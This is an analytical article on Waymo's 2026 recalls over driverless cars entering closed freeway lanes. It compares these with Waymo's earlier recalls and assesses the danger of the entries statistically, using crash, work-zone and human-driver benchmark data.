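The rate fell if the cars passed more than about 85 percent as many closures after the remedy as before. It fell by half or more if they passed at least 1.7 times as many. Either is possible for a growing service, but the rate could also have risen, because the cars had been back on freeways with riders for only three and a half months.

Even if N₁ and N₂ were equal, counts this small would also be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with anything from a 60 percent fall in the underlying rate to a 90 percent rise. Waymo would need nearly twice as many closures after the remedy as before to show with that confidence that the rate had fallen. This calculation treats the entries as independent, which they clearly were not. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, and at least six of the autumn cars probably entered in two groups of three. Counting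 such groups instead of cars leaves too few events for a useful comparison.

The largest known group shrank from seven cars in May to three in November. The new software may have handled most layouts, so fewer cars failed at a confusing one. Waymo may also have noticed the entries sooner and rerouted the rest of the fleet, or fewer cars may have passed those sites.

### Was it a different fault?

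The timing offers some support for a new cause. Waymo listed no entries between July 29, when public freeway rides resumed, and the end of September, then listed 11 in the next 40 days. Even if those 11 came from only four separate occasions, the chance that all four would fall in the last 40 of the 104 days is about 2 percent, assuming freeway driving was steady. Something probably changed around October, unless Waymo only began its list then.

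A later software release could have weakened the remedy. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles are constantly changing, so the software running in October probably differed from the June version. But more freeway driving or more night-time roadworks would produce the same pattern.

The arrival of the sixth-generation vehicles is a weaker explanation. The June recall excluded them, while the November recall covers both generations. Wilkins writes that each of the eight incidents involved fifth- and sixth-generation systems, but this more likely describes the recall's scope, since a single car has only one of them. Nobody has published how many cars of each generation entered closed lanes. If both did, the fault is probably in their shared software rather than in the newer vehicles' smaller set of sensors.

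Waymo's decision to file a new recall is weak evidence of whether the June remedy worked. The new recall let Waymo include newer vehicles and describe closed lanes in general, and those reasons alone may explain the filing. NHTSA could have questioned the June remedy directly, as it has done with Waymo's fix for school buses, but no such inquiry has been reported as of early December.

The most likely explanation is that the remedy only partly fixed the recognition fault. This fits the wording of both recalls and the cones on November 9, and it doesn't require a second fault that happens to produce the same behaviour. A partial fix could still have reduced the rate.

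### What data would decide

Waymo almost certainly has records that could settle most of this. The most useful would be the number of freeway closures its cars passed before and after the remedy, with closed ramps and closed lanes counted separately. Freeway miles would be a rougher substitute, since a car can drive hundreds of miles without passing a closure.

Waymo could also rerun the autumn sites in simulation with the software from before June. Comparing both versions at the same sites would rule out differences in season and road. The cars' logs would also show what the software detected and how it ranked the alternatives.

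| Evidence | Remedy had no effect | Remedy helped but was incomplete | New fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries per closure passed | About the same as in spring | Lower | Higher or lower |
| Pre-June software at the autumn sites | Enters about as often as the newer software | Enters more often | May stay out |
| Errors in the cars' logs | Same as in spring | Same, but at fewer or harder sites | Different |

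The simulation would need to include sites the cars handled correctly as well as the 11 where they failed. If engineers tested only those 11, the newer software would look bad however well it performed elsewhere, because it had already failed at all of them.

The DMV can ask for these records as part of the evidence it requires before Waymo's driverless cars return to California's freeways. It has not said whether it will publish what it receives.

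## How does this recall compare with Waymo's others?

The June 2026 recall was Waymo's sixth, as Popa counted. It came six weeks after Waymo reported its flooded-road recall, so Insurance Journal was also right to call it the second in just over a month. Waymo's first recall was in February 2024, so reports that call this one the fourth since that month miss two. Two more recalls in November brought the total to eight.

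The report dates below come from NHTSA's acknowledgement letters when those dates are earlier than the form's. For example, NHTSA (2024) dated the first report February 13, three days before the form's date.

| Reported | Number | Units | Fault | Trigger | Remedy at filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 13, 2024 | 24E-013 | 444 | Mispredicted the path of a towed vehicle | Two cars hit the same pickup | Installed |
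| June 10, 2024 | 24E-049 | 672 | Failed to avoid poles within the road | One car hit a utility pole | Installed |
| May 12, 2025 | 25E-034 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 16 collisions and an NHTSA investigation | Installed |
| Dec 10, 2025 | 25E084 | 3,067 | Moved off too early after yielding to school buses | Cars passing stopped buses, and an NHTSA investigation | Installed |
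| May 1, 2026 | 26E026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | One empty car drove into flood water | Driving restrictions only |
| June 12, 2026 | 26E035 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway construction zones | 13 entries | Driving restrictions only |
| Nov 19, 2026 | 26E086 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 reported incidents | Driving restrictions only |
| Nov 19, 2026 | – | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | One collision | Installed |

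The number of cars per recall rose tenfold in less than three years, mainly because the fleet grew. Each recall covered all or nearly all of Waymo's driverless cars at the time, so a larger recall does not mean a worse fault.

### What went wrong in each

Waymo's first recall came after two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup in Phoenix. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo mispredicted the pickup's movement and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo hit the pickup several minutes later. Nobody was hurt. As in the Bay Area in May 2026, cars with the same software made the same mistake on the same day.

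The pole recall followed a single low-speed collision in a Phoenix alley, with no passengers on board. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once. The pole had to stand within the road, with no hard edge on the map to separate it from the drivable surface. The software had to give it a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The pole also had to be in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. Waymo changed the software and the map.

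The third recall is more like the construction-zone recall, because a chain or gate across a road also marks it as closed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to how the car detected the barrier or how it responded to it. Waymo did not say which, and it left a similar question open about the construction-zone entries.

Waymo explained the school-bus fault much more fully, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. After stopping for a school bus, a car could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path while the bus still had its stop arm out or its red lights flashing. The feature was already in the software, but it caused this behaviour only after a release dated August 20, 2025,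 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions.

The flood recall followed an incident on April 20, 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove in at reduced speed.

### Do competing goals explain the faults?

Waymo blamed a conflict between driving goals in two of these recalls, and it fixed both by changing the software's priorities. After the school-bus update, the software no longer prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for the bus. The June 2026 update gave construction zones a more appropriate priority relative to other freeway hazards. The evidence is uneven, though, because Waymo did not say how many of the construction-zone entries involved the order of priorities.

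The flood case could fit the same pattern. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and the software may have balanced that risk against the risk of entering the water. But Waymo mentioned no such conflict, and the car may have misjudged the depth. The towed pickup case involved a prediction error. In the pole case, the software assigned the pole too low a damage score, and there is no sign that the car hit it while avoiding some other danger.

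Saying that competing goals link the recalls therefore reads too much into them. The explanation also fits too easily, because a planner weighs several goals in every decision, and almost any wrong manoeuvre can be described afterwards as a wrong ranking of those goals.

The evidence better supports a looser pattern, in which the car detects what matters but responds wrongly. This happened with the school buses and the flood water, and may have happened with some of the gates and cones. The police-signal collision partly fits, since the car had been following the officer's directions until something blocked its view.

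### Repair first or restrict first

Waymo finished updating its cars before it reported each of its first four recalls, so it could describe the problem as already fixed when each recall became public. It reported them between four days (utility pole) and 137 days (chains and gates) after finishing the updates.

The flood recall was the first in which Waymo reported a defect while still developing the final remedy. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It also responded to the Phoenix freeway entries with restrictions. Neither set of restrictions prevented further incidents, as the Bay Area entries and the flooded robotaxi in Atlanta both followed within a month, although the Atlanta car may not have been on the kind of road the flood restrictions covered.

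Restricting when or where cars drive can protect people before engineers understand a fault, and the Austin Independent School District asked Waymo for such limits during the school-bus problem. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a November 20 letter from the district's lawyers, demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper software changes. Axios reported that Waymo refused to suspend service in school districts because it believed its recent fixes were enough. The following May, Waymo took all its driverless cars off freeways the day after some entered construction zones in the Bay Area. Cost may be one reason for the difference, because the district's hours covered both rush hours, whereas a car kept off the freeway can still carry passengers on city streets.

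### Did the school-bus violations stop?

The violations continued, though perhaps less often. By November 20, 2025, the Austin district had recorded 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the remedy, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17 and some of the cars may not have had it yet.

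Later cases are harder to explain that way. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two of its cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed. The total had reached 24 by mid-January. The five violations in the eight weeks after November 20 average about 0.6 a week, less than half the earlier rate, but schools were closed for part of that time.

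At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12 an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to remote assistance about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had correctly stopped the car and requested the relevant information, so the recall's change of priorities would not have prevented this violation. Relying on remote assistance in construction zones carries a similar risk, because an agent can misread the scene there too.

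Hafezizadeh said that some Waymos did not stop before reaching the bus. That differs from the recalled fault, in which cars stopped or started to stop, then moved off again, so the violations probably had more than one cause. Another violation followed on March 25, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370.

NHTSA's recall query into the remedy covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency identified came after the update, but that doesn't show that the rate rose, because nearly a year passed between the end of the update and the query, and only about three months between the faulty release and the end of the update. NHTSA also kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the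 Software Fix* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

Human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses in Austin a little over 7,000 times a year. Waymo's 24 violations in roughly half a school year would be about 0.7 percent of the illegal passes in that time. Its robotaxis seem likely to have made up a smaller share of the traffic meeting stopped buses in such a large city, which would mean they did worse than average, but nobody has published that share.

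### An earlier warning about construction zones

NHTSA was asking about Waymos in construction zones two years before the June recall. In May 2024 it opened an investigation into Waymo's 5th-generation system after 22 reports of unexpected driving, 17 of which involved collisions. The agency later found more incidents, according to its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024). The investigation covered collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and cases where Waymos appeared to disobey traffic controls.

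Waymo had reported collisions to NHTSA under a standing order, but the agency used publicly available reports to identify other incidents, including cars entering construction zones or driving toward oncoming traffic. If a car entered a construction zone without hitting anything, the agency might therefore learn of it only because someone had filmed it.

NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, after 14 months, with no further action. It cited two recalls and its analysis of the data, according to *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025). One was the utility-pole recall, and the other was almost certainly the recall over chains and gates, which Waymo traced to this investigation in its chronology. Neither dealt with construction zones, although Asianet Newsable (2025) named them among the behaviours that had prompted the inquiry.

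Little is public about what those cars did, so it is hard to judge how much of a warning this was. Waymo did not yet offer freeway rides to the public, so the entries were probably on city streets, at lower speeds and with different signs. Waymo could not have predicted the Bay Area failures in detail from them, but they gave it a reason to test closures thoroughly before it opened freeway service in November 2025.

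### What frequent recalls mean

Waymo reported four recalls in the 22 months to December 2025 and another four in less than seven months of 2026. Critics see the later ones as signs of recurring faults. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December 2025 recall had not fully fixed the problem, and Wilkins described a company struggling to control its cars. Waymo presents recalls as routine maintenance. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, called the school-bus fixes part of a "commitment to continuous improvement", according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

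A growing fleet would have more recalls even if its software were no worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault appears once every ten million miles. Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week in October 2025, so the fault would appear about every five weeks. In a fleet driving a tenth as far, it would appear about once a year. Waymo also keeps records from all its cars, whereas an ordinary carmaker would seldom hear that one of its vehicles had hit a pole in an alley.

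Whether Waymo reports promptly is a separate matter, and its own chronologies give a mixed answer.

| Recall | First event listed | Days until the report |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | December 11, 2023 | 64 |
| Utility pole | May 21, 2024 | 20 |
| Chains and gates | December 4, 2022 | 890 |
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | 79 |
| Flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | 11 |
| Construction zones | April 11, 2026 | 62 |

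The flood and pole recalls support Waymo's reading. In each case the company reported a defect within three weeks of a single event that hurt nobody. The chain and gate recall took almost two and a half years and came only after a federal investigation. The towed-pickup recall was in between. Waymo told NHTSA about the collisions within four days, but its Safety Board didn't decide to file a report until the day of the company's fifth discussion with the agency.

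The claim that Waymo sees every event in its fleet is also too strong. The company found its first school-bus case through its own monitoring. But when NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 after an incident with a bus in Atlanta, it thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, given how far the cars had driven. The Austin school district then found its cases by reviewing footage from its own bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, though Waymo may already have known about some of them. A recording is only useful if something flags it for review, and a car that fails to recognise a stop arm or a row of cones may not flag the event.

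The number of recalls is therefore a poor measure of Waymo's safety. Problems that return after a remedy are better evidence of weak repairs. None of the later recalls concerns towed vehicles, poles or gates, but cars kept passing school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after Waymo had updated the whole fleet. In both cases, Waymo had declared the update complete within two weeks of starting it.

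## How dangerous were the entries?

Waymo has reported no collision from any of the 24 entries it described to NHTSA, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. But 24 entries is a small sample, and in the worst case a car would hit a road crew at freeway speed. Waymo's general crash record is much better than that of human drivers, but it comes almost entirely from city streets, so it is weak evidence about this danger.

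### What a car can meet behind the cones

Workers in a closed lane may be on foot with their backs to the road, among parked trucks and rollers. Pavement may also be missing, leaving a trench or a drop of several inches. That was a real possibility in Phoenix, where the entries happened during pavement repairs, but Waymo did not describe the state of the road.

The distance a car needs to stop is

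d = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is how quickly it slows down. Suppose a car is going 65 mph, or 95 feet a second, takes half a second to react and then brakes firmly on dry pavement, losing 22.5 feet per second of speed every second. It travels 48 feet before braking and 202 feet while braking, or 250 feet in all.

If a worker stepped out from behind a parked truck 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 65 mph, the car would still be going about 46 mph when it hit them, which would probably kill them. From 35 mph, the car would stop in 84 feet, 66 feet short of the worker. If the crew had stripped the lane to loose gravel and the car could brake only half as hard, it would need about 450 feet to stop from 65 mph.

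A Waymo that wrongly enters a closed lane can still detect what is in it. The reported fault concerned closures, not people or vehicles, and Elliot Slade said his car swerved around the construction trucks on Highway 101. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that on city streets, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. A person who drives through a row of cones may be drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, and may not notice a truck either. A Waymo is probably less dangerous in a closed lane than such a driver. But a car that needs 250 feet to stop can't stop within 150, even if it detects the hazard, and a trench is harder to detect than a truck.

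### Who dies in work zones

Deaths in US work zones fell from 905 in 2023 to 850 in 2024, according to FHWA figures in ATSSA's *New statistics show decline in work zone fatalities*. The National Safety Council's *Work Zones* breaks down the 2024 deaths as follows.

| People killed in work zones, 2024 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Drivers | 523 |
| Pedestrians, including workers on foot | 156 |
| Passengers | 150 |
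| Cyclists | 13 |
| Other and unknown | 8 |

*It's Time to Take Work Zone Safety Seriously*, from LHSFNA, a health and safety fund for construction laborers, cites a separate federal count of deaths at work, with 61 in highway work zones in 2024, up from 48 in 2023. That would be about 7 percent of the 850, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same deaths. CDC's *Highway Work Zone Safety* lists 105 workers on foot among the 891 people killed in 2022, or 12 percent. By either count, most of the dead were road users.

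The proportions would probably differ for cars that enter closed lanes. Many work-zone crashes happen in the open lanes, where traffic slows and merges, and the victims there are mostly in vehicles. A car in a closed lane is much closer to the crew. Its passengers are also in danger, because the car could hit a parked road roller at speed.

Darkness adds to the danger. Crews often close freeway lanes at night, and according to FHWA, more than half of the fatal work-zone crashes in 2024 happened then.

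It is unclear how often human drivers enter closures, and nobody seems to have published a rate to compare with Waymo's 24 entries. Michigan had 6,097 work-zone crashes in 2024, 15 of them fatal, and the largest group happened where lanes were closed, according to Daily Press' *Keeping work zones safe* (2025). The newspaper attributed most work-zone crashes to inattentive or distracted drivers. But these figures include cars that hit each other in the queue for the open lane, and omit drivers who went through the cones and came out without hitting anything.

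### Waymo's record on city streets

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
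|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |

These rates imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,024 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are about 3 and 58. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in that distance.

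Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the kinds of road its cars use, and exclude freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The per-driver rate is the fair comparison for a Waymo that crashes after 100 miles.

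The researchers then adjust the crash rates for human drivers in two ways. They raise the injury crash rate because NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 32 percent of injury crashes. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. In data through July 2024, this weighting raised the human rates by 18 to 29 percent, according to release notes from Waymo (2025).

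Both adjustments are reasonable, and each makes Waymo look better. Without the first, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Without either, using the 29 percent from 2024, it would still be about 66 percent. The serious-injury benchmark has no correction for unreported crashes, so it may slightly understate how often human drivers have serious-injury crashes.

### What the studies found

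Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals. In their first comparison, over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers, as summarized in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The reduction was 96 percent for crashes at intersections and 85 percent for suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

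Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo had 88 percent fewer for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than human drivers had. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent in a comparison with people driving recent cars that have modern safety features.

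The IIHS study is the most independent of these, but it also relies on Waymo's mileage figures. Teoh and his colleagues read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the reduction for injury crashes as 81 percent, very close to Waymo's figure.

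IIHS found that Waymo had 76 percent fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's page shows 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crashes and different years. IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without weighting the result toward the busy districts where robotaxis work.

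These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on city streets, but the result doesn't automatically apply to freeways. About 46 percent of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided would have been collisions with other vehicles at intersections, which freeways don't have. The reduction in rear-end collisions, which are common on freeways, was only 48 percent.

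### How many of the miles were on freeways?

Waymo has not published its freeway mileage. On its data page, it calls the mileage "limited" and says it will compare freeways separately once it has enough miles. It is unclear whether the 271.3 million total includes freeway miles. The IIHS study includes none because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the years it covers.

Waymo's total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and its cars drove about 100 million more in the first half of 2026. Including the last weeks of 2025, they covered roughly 90 million miles on all roads between the start of public freeway rides in November and the pause in May. That figure is a rough ceiling on their freeway miles, since the freeway trips employees took before November probably added little.

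The freeway share of those 90 million miles must have been small. Waymo initially offered freeway trips only to some riders in three areas. In late April 2026 it was still testing its cars on Austin's freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026), and Atlanta had no freeway service.

If a tenth of the miles were on freeways (a share assumed for illustration), that would be 9 million miles. Human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes over that distance at the city-street rate, which is only a rough guide to freeways. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then have about a 15 percent chance of having none, so even a freeway record with no such crashes would so far be weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) raised a similar limitation, that the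 cars' record comes from urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

### What 24 entries without a collision can show

Waymo's statistics cover only crashes, so they leave out a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything, even if it passes within three feet of a worker. The danger of an entry is the chance of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, and the statistics measure neither for closed lanes.

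The 24 entries give some information about the chance. If each carried the same chance p of a collision, and they were independent, the chance that all 24 would end safely is (1 − p)²⁴. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with no collisions:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

None of the 24 entries led to a collision, so the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a collision is about 12 percent per entry. The true chance may be far lower, but 24 entries are too few to rule out one collision in every nine or ten.

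The entries were not independent, because several cars often entered on the same day, perhaps at the same site. If the lane was empty for the first car, it was probably empty for the next one too, so the later cars added little information about the danger. If the same-day entries in Phoenix, in the Bay Area and on each of two days in November count as one occasion each, the 24 entries may represent only about ten occasions.

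The list may also be incomplete, because Waymo mentioned unspecified "other events" in its June report. Any missing entries were probably harmless, since Waymo has to report collisions to NHTSA under a standing order. Adding harmless entries would lower the bound.

| Assumption | Safe trials | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 entries were independent | 24 | 12 percent per entry |
| Each group counts once | About 10 | 26 percent per occasion |
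| 76 more harmless entries occurred, all independent | 100 | 3 percent per entry |

Even a chance of injury far below these bounds would be alarming. Suppose an entry lasts half a mile and has a 1 percent chance of causing an injury. By Waymo's benchmark, an average human driver has about a 0.0002 percent chance of an injury crash over half a mile of city street, so the entry would be about 5,000 times as dangerous. Yet 24 such entries would have a 79 percent chance of causing no injuries.

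The entries look less serious when weighed against the safety benefit of the whole fleet. At the 12 percent upper bound, 24 entries would produce about three collisions on average. In March 2026 Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 26 between the first entry in April and the last in November. So even on pessimistic assumptions, the entries probably did not cancel out the fleet's safety benefit, unless a single collision killed several workers. But that benefit comes from driving on city streets, so Waymo can keep it while its cars stay off freeways.

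### How safe is safe enough?

Bryan Reimer of MIT considers human drivers a reasonable starting point for judging robotaxis, but told Sataua that to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". He thinks people expect robots to do better than humans. Taken literally, an order of magnitude means ten times safer. Waymo's cars have serious-injury crashes about a twentieth as often as human drivers, but the reduction for all injury crashes is less than sixfold, so they meet the tenfold standard only for serious injuries. Reimer did not give a number, and the right one can't be determined from crash data.

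His other objection is that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles from past years may be weak evidence about the current cars. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that splitting them by software release would leave too few crashes to compare. The first half of 2026 did account for about 37 percent of all the miles. Waymo's answer is good for common crashes but weaker for rare mistakes, because one faulty release can introduce new mistakes without visibly changing the average, as happened with school buses after August 2025.

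No group representing road workers appears to have commented publicly on Waymo's entries, although the workers face much of the risk. The laborers' fund has called the rise in work-zone deaths part of a "decade-long crisis".

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, a group of state highway safety offices, gave the most direct reply to the critics. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* reprints his statement on the IIHS study, in which he objected that people expect self-driving cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He wanted the cars "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles", not by one viral video or isolated incident, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is a strong argument against taking Waymo's cars off city streets, but it is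 weaker for freeways, which the study he was praising excludes. Adkins also spoke in July, before the autumn entries made it harder to call the problem isolated.

Waymo makes a related argument on its data page, citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND compared introducing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than humans with waiting years for much safer ones, and its model showed that introducing them earlier could prevent more harm. But a regulator can let the cars keep driving on city streets while their maker fixes a known fault on freeways, as the California DMV did in November.

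Keeping the cars off freeways could still make some riders less safe. Some will take the freeway with a human driver instead and lose whatever safety advantage Waymo has there. Others will take a Waymo on city streets, where human drivers generally crash more often per mile than on freeways, and robotaxis may too. Without Waymo's freeway crash rate, nobody outside the company can calculate whether this added risk outweighs the benefit of preventing entries into construction zones. A ban only at night would keep fewer trips off freeways, but it might not have prevented the April 19 entries in Phoenix, since that closure ran through the whole weekend.
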